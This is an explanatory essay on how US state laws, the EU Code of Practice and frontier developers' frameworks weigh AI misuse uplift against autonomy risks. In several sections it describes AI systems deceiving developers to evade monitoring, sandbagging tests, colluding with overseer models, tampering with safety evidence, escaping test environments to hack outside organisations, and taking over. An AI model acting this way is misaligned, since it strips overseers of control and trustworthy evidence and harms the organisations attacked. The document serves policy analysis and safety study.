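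It is unclear how much this exclusion covers. It plainly covers a model that repeats a textbook page. But when a model collects scattered facts, puts them in order and works out why a particular attempt failed, its help may not exist anywhere else in a similar form, even if every fact is public.

The exclusion applies only to information, so it mostly narrows the weapons clause. The law does not exempt an agent's actions just because a person could already do something similar with ordinary software. It does exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

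### Which incidents developers must report

The reporting rules give autonomy more weight than misuse, and do so more clearly than the definition does. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it injures even one person. Harm from a model's help with weapons qualifies only if it reaches the casualty or damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, or if someone also stole or tampered with the model's weights and a person was hurt.

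A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is no equivalent requirement for a near miss in misuse. If a jailbroken model gives a user good advice on making a nerve agent and the police arrest him before he uses it, the developer has no critical safety incident to report unless injuries reach the floor.

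The deception rule still leaves out a good deal. An agent could break out of its test environment and hack another company without any apparent deception of its developer. If nobody were hurt, the reporting duty might not apply, even though outsiders would surely want to know.

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a confidential summary every three months. This requirement extends the law to models that no customer has used.

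SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to large developers. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them, and then follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes this as a very light-touch approach that prescribes no particular standards. A developer could therefore comply while setting a low threshold for weapons help and a very high one for loss of control, or the reverse.

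### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced an earlier term, which also covered CBRN weapons and autonomous conduct, with California's wording. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

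New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's minimum harm threshold, three clauses, exclusion for public information and four kinds of critical safety incident, so it has all the same imbalances between uplift and autonomy. A large developer that operates in both states gains nothing by choosing one state's definition over the other's.

New York differs mainly in enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. For agents, this is an improvement on 15 days, because a model that is evading control may still be running when the developer finds out. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model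 in the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer violates its own framework.

The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. This might make thresholds easier to compare, for instance if developers had to report test results in a common form. The law doesn't clearly give the office the power to choose the thresholds itself.

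### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess.

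| Risk | What the Code covers | Uplift or autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, or significantly greater impact, in making, acquiring or using weapons; also accidents | Mainly uplift |
| Cyber offence | The same for large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including through automation | Both |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Autonomy |
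| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Either |

The cyber entry covers a model that only advises an attacker, which California's definition does not. The loss-of-control entry is also broader than California's clause because it includes self-replication and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. A signatory therefore can't treat automated research as a purely commercial matter.

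For all four risks, signatories must work out how harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and watch for problems after release. They must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the Code lets signatories use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, but it doesn't allow this for the four in the table. A framework with no tier for cyber offence or loss of control would therefore fall short, even if it covered biology well. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework around the same four categories.

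This gives uplift and autonomy equal standing on paper, but their treatment in practice depends heavily on where each company sets its tiers, and the Code sets no common level. It gives no baseline or number for "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". Signatories must justify their tiers and include a safety margin for factors such as weak testing and later improvements in capability, so a regulator at least has something specific to dispute.

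The Code also treats autonomy as a cause of several risks. It lists the abilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, evade oversight, self-replicate and automate AI research among the possible sources of risk. A provider should consider these wherever they bear on a risk, so a model's ability to run a long operation without human help could raise its cyber rating as well as its rating for loss of control. This fits the technology better than a sharp division into misuse and autonomy, because the harm an agent can do by hacking depends partly on how long it can work unaided.

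Some testing rules matter more for one kind of risk. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the relevant malicious users would be, which is essential for measuring uplift. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that hides its knowledge of chemistry can spoil an uplift test, but deception is a bigger problem when testing for loss of control, because testers need to know how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

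The Code's timing suits misuse somewhat better than autonomy, because agents can act inside a company before release. Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. During development, they may rely on lighter tests at points they choose, followed by more thorough assessment if the results call for it.

### The AI Office's new powers

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Neither of the American state laws gives an agency comparable power to take a model off the market because it is too dangerous.

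The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Controlled uplift studies and long agent tests take a lot of skilled labour, so the Office will probably depend heavily on what companies send it.

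Those submissions may be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Most of the evaluations focus on ordinary public release and cover programmes that give trusted users more access less consistently. Companies have worked on misuse thresholds for longer in biology than in any other domain. If regulators struggle to compare results there, they are unlikely to find it easier for loss of control, where the dangerous ability is less clearly defined.

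The Office's early enforcement has nevertheless concerned autonomy. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) singled out AI acting outside human control and threats to European cybersecurity as risks that had recently drawn public attention. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

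Euronews reports that the case has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. It seems fairly clear that the Code does, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout development, including before a model reaches the market. But the Code is voluntary, and fines depend on the Act. If the Act doesn't cover such escapes, the EU's rule on loss of control would not apply in testing environments, where loss of control has actually happened.

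### What the UK institute measures

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release and with the developer's agreement. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter praised it for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and observed that it has no regulation to enforce. It can tell a developer that a model is dangerous but can't order the developer to act.

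The institute's work covers uplift and autonomy about equally. In chemistry and biology, it asks models expert-level questions, tests how well they plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, and studies whether they help people without specialist training. In cybersecurity, it uses tasks ranked by how much experience a human would need to complete them, and simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. Its autonomy evaluations include tests of the individual skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying its weights to another machine.

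The institute summarized its results in a December 2025 trends report. In chemistry and biology, the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts on its question sets. In cybersecurity, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The best success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures are a year old, and today's models are much stronger.

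The three results can't be compared directly. A model that answers questions better than a PhD holder hasn't been shown to give help that a novice could use in a laboratory. The self-replication score shows what models can do in simplified conditions when instructed to, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Neither score gives the probability of a disaster, so the higher one doesn't identify the larger risk.

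Cost is also likely to make evidence on autonomy more up to date than evidence on uplift. An agent test can run thousands of times on a computer, while an uplift study needs volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory. By the time an uplift study appears, the models it describes may no longer be in use.

### What the US centre measures

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. In its announcement, the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and also told the centre to assess AI systems from foreign adversaries. The announcement did not mention loss of control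 or automated research.

The centre's predecessor had evaluated a somewhat wider range of capabilities. In late 2024, it worked with the UK institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published results on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, the last of which is directly relevant to automated research.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. Its security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American frontier agents to follow the malicious instructions. The evaluation did not measure how much the models would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the models could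 replicate or escape control.

Hijacking an AI agent doesn't fit neatly as either uplift or autonomy. A malicious person starts the attack, but the harm comes from actions the agent takes while working for someone else, who didn't want them. A successful hijacker gains more when the agent can do more without supervision.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute helped lead an international exercise, with Japan and the UK among the participants, that tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or carried out cyberattacks. Much of the exercise concerned agents failing in everyday use in several languages, which is far less severe than the catastrophes that frontier thresholds address.

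### Who sets the thresholds?

Measuring a capability is different from setting a threshold. An evaluator might find that a model passes 60% of self-replication tests. Someone must still decide what pass rate, whether 30%, 60% or 90%, requires the developer to add safeguards. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine.

The UK and US institutes measure capabilities and set no binding thresholds. California and New York define how much harm counts as catastrophic, then require developers to choose the capability thresholds. The EU requires providers to write tiers for each of its four risks and can challenge their reasoning. These laws also set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 training operations, which determine whose models the rules cover but don't show whether a model is better at chemistry or at working alone.

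Developers decide how to weigh uplift against autonomy even where the law requires them to have thresholds. This follows an arrangement that governments accepted at the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The arrangement made sense because companies knew their models best and regulators had few tests they could trust, but it also lets each company choose the standard by which others will judge it.

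Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit, with companies free to set stricter ones. They note that enforcement would require an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences. The EU's AI Office gained roughly these powers two weeks after their paper appeared, but it still has no common threshold to enforce.

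## The case that misuse uplift should weigh more

The law lets developers choose their own thresholds, so their reasons matter. Meta (2025) was unusually open about why it put misuse first in its original *Frontier AI Framework*. It started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent rather than with model abilities, worked out how someone might use a model to cause each one, and set its thresholds by how much the model would help. This led it to focus on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta argued that this method let it concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly pose.

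On this view, an ability such as working alone for a week is dangerous only when it is part of a route to a particular disaster, so the threshold should describe that route. The view is most persuasive for biological weapons.

### Why an answer might be enough

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to the release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each. Experts can debate each stage separately. They don't have to predict a model's goals, because a human supplies the intent and does the physical work. Arguments about misaligned agents also depend on what goals training gives a model, and people disagree sharply about that.

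A model may not need to be very advanced to help someone misuse it, since chatbots are good at explaining things to non-experts. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know which ones could do great harm or how to acquire and use them.

Small amounts of help can also add up. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is

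0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If a model raises the chance at every step to 70%, the total becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The help looks modest at any single step, but overall it makes success more than five times as likely. These numbers are invented, and the steps of a real attack wouldn't be independent, but a fairly ordinary model could matter because small gains at each step multiply.

The same multiplication can also weaken the argument. If one step is delicate laboratory work at which the novice has a 1% chance, and the model can't improve that, the chance of completing all five steps stays below 1% however good the advice on the other four. Relying on people therefore makes the path more believable but also gives it a weak point. Meta acknowledged that the route to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and depends on many things besides the model. Uplift trials are meant to measure how much of the difficulty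 a model can remove.

The risk of misuse also grows with the number of people who can use a model. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its concern about basic weapons help was that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. If ten million people use a chatbot and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, the chatbot has ten such users, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. This argument is much weaker for a model that only a company's own staff can use.

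Finally, a pandemic can't be undone. A company can shut down a misbehaving AI agent and restore its files from a backup, but withdrawing a chatbot won't stop an epidemic it has already helped to start. OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent as dangerous as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences available.

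*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, instead calls biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" for models that people reach through a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and the company could notice it and withdraw the model. This argument seems reasonable for most hacking but much less so for contagious diseases, where the first successful attack might also be the worst. It also doesn't apply to models with public weights, which nobody can recall. Meta said it intended to keep releasing such models, so it had a particular reason to worry about misuse before release.

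### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. Tracking a capability means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards for when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI drew partly on the four criteria in Meta's framework and added measurability as a separate one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses similar ideas in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It explains the special treatment of some risks partly by their scale, their credible path to extreme harm, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

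A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's explanation for reclassifying autonomy doesn't go through them one by one, so the verdicts below are partly a reconstruction.

| Criterion | Biological uplift | General autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Met: experts can describe the stages of an attack and where a model would help | Doubtful in 2025: the path usually ran through another danger, such as hacking |
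| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Met, but loosely: tests cover knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Not met: tests showed what agents could do, but not how much harm would follow |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met, especially for contagious agents | Met if the path is real |
| Net new: impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with earlier tools, such as those of 2021 | Met for novices, though some states could already do it | Met for agents that adapt; less clear for simple self-copying, which computer worms already do |
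| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it | Met for a pandemic | Met for a lasting loss of control, but not for an agent that staff can switch off |

Autonomy does worst on the first two criteria, which concern how well people understand a danger. It does about as well as biology on the other three, which concern the harm itself, if a real path to that harm exists.

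Autonomy looked less plausible as a source of severe harm partly because OpenAI had already assigned the worst things an autonomous agent might do to other categories. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction, but it already tracks cyberattacks in a separate category. Its definition of autonomous replication requires a model to cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". With hacking, weapons and self-improvement excluded, it is hard to think of much that would kill thousands of people.

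OpenAI still counts some autonomy in other risk categories. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The gap in measurability is smaller than the table may suggest. Testers could already time how long agents worked and check whether they could copy themselves, but they couldn't convert those results into a chance of severe harm. Biology has a milder version of the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Meta conceded in a footnote that evaluation science couldn't yet quantify uplift definitively, and it left the final assessment to senior staff.

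### How developers dropped general autonomy

General autonomy was once among the main dangers developers planned to test for. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. That December, OpenAI listed "model autonomy" as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and persuasion. Google DeepMind made autonomy one of its four domains in May 2024. By the end of April 2025, all three had removed it or reduced its status.

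In October 2024, Anthropic became the first to change when it turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster work on stronger safeguards, but it would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections. The same update added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

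This judgement was about how dangerous replication was, as well as how hard it was to test. In 2024, a model that could copy itself to a rented server couldn't do much once it got there. Anthropic's reasoning at the time doesn't show that a far more capable model with the same skill would be safe, since such a model could do a great deal. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for replication.

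Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold was a misuse threshold from the start. It covered models that could replicate themselves on rented hardware. The company feared that such a model would be hard to contain if someone misused it, since lack of money or computing power would no longer limit its activity. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the main goal for autonomy as finding out what threat actors could do with a model, the same goal as for biology and cybersecurity. Misaligned AI appeared only in a list of possible future additions.

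Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* appeared on 4 February 2025, one day after Meta's framework. It had no autonomy domain, but it had two levels for "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The first level had almost the same wording as Google's current stealth level, and the remedy was to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. At the second level, such monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google DeepMind offered only a research programme. Google DeepMind took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was.

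The sections that define these levels don't explain why the autonomy domain disappeared, but Google DeepMind seems to have split it, putting harm that people direct under weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and harm that the model directs under deceptive alignment. This leaves a gap, because if a criminal told a model to rent servers and copy itself onto them, the model might not reach any of the new levels unless it was also good at hacking, AI research or evading oversight.

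OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category in April 2025. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because it thought self-improvement could cause a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities, a distinct danger it considered plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It moved long-range autonomy and replication to a separate list, the Research Categories, because its accounts of how they would cause severe harm were still immature. OpenAI promised to keep developing those accounts and matching tests, and said it might respond by making replication a tracked category again.

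The move had practical effects because OpenAI's promise to publish capability test results covers tracked categories but not Research Categories, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. The critique adds that OpenAI probably hadn't decided when, or even whether, to measure the Research Categories. It calls this a serious omission because long-range autonomy may be the most important ability for deciding when to add safeguards against misalignment.

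### Hard to measure is not the same as safe

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories in the same revision, even though a nuclear explosion is clearly severe. Its reasons were that it can't fully study the risk by itself, because much of the necessary information is classified, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. Only the second reason bears on the size of the risk, so a capability's place among the Research Categories is poor evidence that it is safe.

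The main objection to using the five criteria to rank dangers is that a risk must meet all of them, so one that fails only on measurability gets no threshold, just like one that fails on every criterion. A developer could therefore end up with the strictest rules for the dangers it understands best.

Supporters of the criteria reasonably reply that if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold will apply either to every model or to none. Meta wanted criteria it could implement and use to make decisions based on evidence. Developers also have a limited number of skilled testers, and testing for a vague category can take up a lot of their time.

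The reply justifies leaving a vague autonomy level out of a table of thresholds, but not having no safeguards at all. A developer can tie safeguards to something it can measure, as OpenAI did when it based its monitoring of reinforcement learning on a model's general ability. The Hugging Face breach also makes it much harder to argue that autonomy has no plausible path to harm. The breach did far less damage than what OpenAI defines as severe, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

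Critics can also object that the "net new" criterion, which is meant to pick out new harms, favours familiar ones. To apply it, a developer must describe an outcome precisely enough to show that nobody could have brought it about with older tools. This is feasible for a biological attack by a novice, because there is a long record of what individuals, groups and states have managed, but there is no such record for a population of AI agents that nobody controls. OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it accepts that new risks may require significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred.

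This objection is weaker than the one about measurement. Agents that can plan and adapt for days did not exist in 2021, so a developer that could describe the harm they might do could easily show that it was new. Describing the harm is harder, and that is a problem of plausibility.

### What the argument supports

The argument strongly supports firm thresholds on biological uplift in widely available models. Experts know how the harm could happen, some people want to commit mass murder, and a mistake could be permanent. If a developer could add only one more team of testers, it would have good reason to have them test for biological uplift rather than for a loosely worded autonomy level. The case is weaker for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater.

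It is harder to conclude from this that misuse should weigh more than autonomy. That would require comparing the two risks, which the developers didn't do when they explained why they dropped general autonomy. Anthropic judged one ability at one level, and OpenAI judged how mature its own analysis was. All three companies also introduced or kept a narrower threshold for something AI might do by itself, whether advancing AI research or undermining human control. They seem to have found "autonomy" too broad a category to be useful, but that doesn't mean they considered it harmless.

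Meta has since changed its position as well. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 document, adds loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk and changes the test for its thresholds. The original reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, while the new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is better suited to a model that helps a little at every step.

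Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is an example of a more specific autonomy threshold. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. People can dispute how likely this is, but it is the kind of causal path Meta asked for. Measurement is still a problem, since Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A threshold like this could therefore meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion but fail its measurability criterion.

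## The case that autonomy should weigh more

People who want to give autonomy more weight can accept that it is hard to measure. They think the danger could be so large, and begin so early, that developers shouldn't wait for good tests. Paul Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened a series of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, as humans are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

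Takeover is only one reason to weigh autonomy more heavily. Most of the four separate arguments for doing so hold even if AI systems do exactly what they are told.

### Fewer people to recruit

Most people who want to commit mass murder lack the skills to do it, and few of those who have the skills are willing. A chatbot can teach the skills, but an agent that does the work itself also reduces the need for willing people.

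Suppose a plot needs ten people, each with a 20% chance of backing out or going to the police. The chance that nobody does is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If agents do the work of eight of them, it becomes

0.8² = 64%

The plot is now about six times as likely to hold together, although the numbers are invented and real conspirators influence each other. If an agent can also do the one difficult step at which a novice would fail, the novice's lack of skill no longer matters. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries in *An Alien Mind* (2026) about extreme concentration of power once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what used to take thousands of experts.

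None of this requires a misaligned model. A criminal would prefer an obedient agent, so aligning models more closely with users' wishes could make the problem worse. The argument is therefore as much about misuse as about autonomy, and a developer could act on it by including autonomy in its misuse thresholds, as OpenAI did in its Critical level for biology.

The argument is most convincing for hacking, where every step happens on a computer. For biological weapons, someone or something still has to do the laboratory work. Agents might get people to help without telling them the purpose, and Pachocki expects some agents to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also thinks an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit allies and exploit conflicts between people.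 But every helper is another person who might notice something odd, so agents would reduce the shortage of willing people without ending it.

### Harm that no user wants

A misuse threshold is useful only if somebody wants to misuse the model, but an agent with the wrong aims could cause harm even while working for a well-intentioned user.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) makes this argument about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It argues that such a system would very likely be goal-oriented, would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and would be lethally dangerous if it did. The essay presents the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

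Another reason to worry about a model's own aims is that its copies have much the same tendencies, so a flaw that appears in one copy may appear in a million of them when they meet the same situation. Misuse is limited because users' intentions vary and few people are murderous, but that gives no protection against a flaw that all the copies share.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed avoiding the problem by building capable AI that explains and predicts but has no goals to act on. But other people will want agents. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people "can and will" turn tools into agents, and will remove the human from the loop once that human no longer contributes. If he is right, a model's lack of agency at release is weak evidence of how people will use it a month later.

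Of the four arguments, only this one depends entirely on misalignment. An agent may go too far in pursuit of an ordinary goal, even if it doesn't hate people or have a secret plan. In the Hugging Face breach, according to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating humans but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

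An agent that exceeds its instructions is still far from causing a catastrophe, though. Bensinger and colleagues' argument concerns systems far beyond human ability, and a developer can't use it to decide whether to set the threshold at tasks lasting a day, a month or a year. A threshold of one day will catch a lot of useful and harmless software.

### Defeating the other safeguards

OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". If so, autonomy matters for the misuse thresholds too, because those thresholds work only while the developer can trust its tests and keep its safeguards running.

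Suppose an agent helps run a company's safety tests and alters the results so that a new model appears to fall below the biology threshold. The company releases the model without the safeguards it needed, and a poisoner gets useful advice from it. A person does the poisoning, and the biology threshold may have been well written, but the failure began with an agent that nobody was watching closely enough.

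OpenAI lists several ways a model might undermine safeguards, including colluding with the models that oversee it, planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in a test than in real conditions. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, it proposes using a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for automated research. Once research is automated, AI systems may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

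An agent that disables OpenAI's monitors makes every kind of misuse harder to catch. Misuse mostly doesn't make autonomy harder to control in the same way, since someone who learns how to make a poison leaves the monitors running. This is a good reason to deal with autonomy first, even for a developer who thinks bioterrorism is the larger risk.

The argument covers both a misaligned agent that might attack a safeguard on its own initiative and an obedient one that a malicious employee might order to do so.

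But OpenAI's warning is about autonomy combined with hacking ability. An agent that could complete month-long tasks but couldn't break into anything would pose little threat to a monitor. A developer could therefore set a threshold for the combination and none for general autonomy. Some defences, such as police investigations, also lie outside the developer's systems. Errors in an AI company's logs may delay the start of an investigation, but they don't stop it.

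### Everything arriving at once

Anthropic gives automated AI research its own threshold because it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Anthropic also mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fast automated progress might be dangerous. It tests only AI research for now because models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess.

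The danger is that faster AI progress could produce a harmful capability before the safeguards against it are ready. Suppose a developer expects its models to become able to design new biological weapons in 24 months, and needs 18 months to prepare adequate safeguards. It has six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and safeguards take as long as before, the capability arrives in 12 months and the safeguards are six months late.

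Safety work might speed up as well. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and Pachocki wants automated researchers to work on alignment. He also says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. That is bad for safety, because progress in finding more efficient algorithms is much easier to score than progress in making models trustworthy. Passing laws, building vaccine factories and negotiating international agreements may not speed up much at all.

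Even an obedient research system that never deceived anyone could cause this problem by giving its owner, or a thief, dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to an interview, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano argues, China could steal the most advanced system during a rapid acceleration, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of the algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now".

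In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems automate research at a leading company and their developers lose control of them. This combination of acceleration and misalignment is more frightening than acceleration alone, but acceleration alone is still dangerous.

An automated research threshold is most useful as an early warning, and Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. A sceptic can fairly say that faster research harms nobody directly, and that any weapons ability it produces should still trigger the weapons threshold. But relying on the weapons threshold works only if the company can test new models as fast as it makes them, and uplift studies that need volunteers and laboratories can't easily run at double speed.

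### Why release is too late

An agent may be writing code, running experiments and training the next model on the company's own computers long before a release. A safeguard that starts on release day is in time for most misuse by the public, but may come months too late for sabotage or accelerated AI development.

METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warned in 2025 about the dangers of powerful models that companies use only internally. Part of the problem is that an agent inside the company may have access to the weights and the training code. Anthropic also points out in its recommendations that internal tools can be less restricted than customer products. According to Patel, Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it.

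People who worry about autonomy want thresholds that apply during training and internal use. Google's research thresholds already apply to high-risk internal use. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the company's newer rules, the monitoring system pages staff if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

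Early thresholds have drawbacks. A company can't fully test a model it hasn't finished training, so it must rely on forecasts and tests of partly trained versions. It may also have to delay models that would be useful for defence. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, but he doesn't think this need excuses recklessness.

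Misuse can also happen before release, if an employee abuses a model or someone steals it. Those risks justify security and access controls during development, but not the full set of public safeguards. The timing argument is much stronger for autonomy, because the whole danger can be present before the model has any customers.

### Capability without propensity

Sceptics reply that being able to do something terrible is different from being likely to do it. A bus driver could drive off a bridge, and we don't respond by banning buses. For a model acting on its own initiative,

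P(harm) = P(model is able to cause it) × P(model does so, given that it is able)

The second number reflects the model's propensity, or how inclined it is to use an ability in a given way. If that number is close to zero, the risk is also close to zero.

Even Christiano's estimates leave a large gap between an AI being able to take over and actually doing so. According to Patel, he sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. His 10% estimate, according to the article on it, is for an actual takeover next year. Dividing 10% by 33% gives about a 30% chance of a takeover if such a system existed. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from different occasions and may rest on different assumptions. Still, he evidently doesn't think a system able to take over is certain to do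 so.

The reply works well against the argument about harm that no user wants. It does little against the other three arguments, because a human can supply the bad intentions, and research can accelerate without any.

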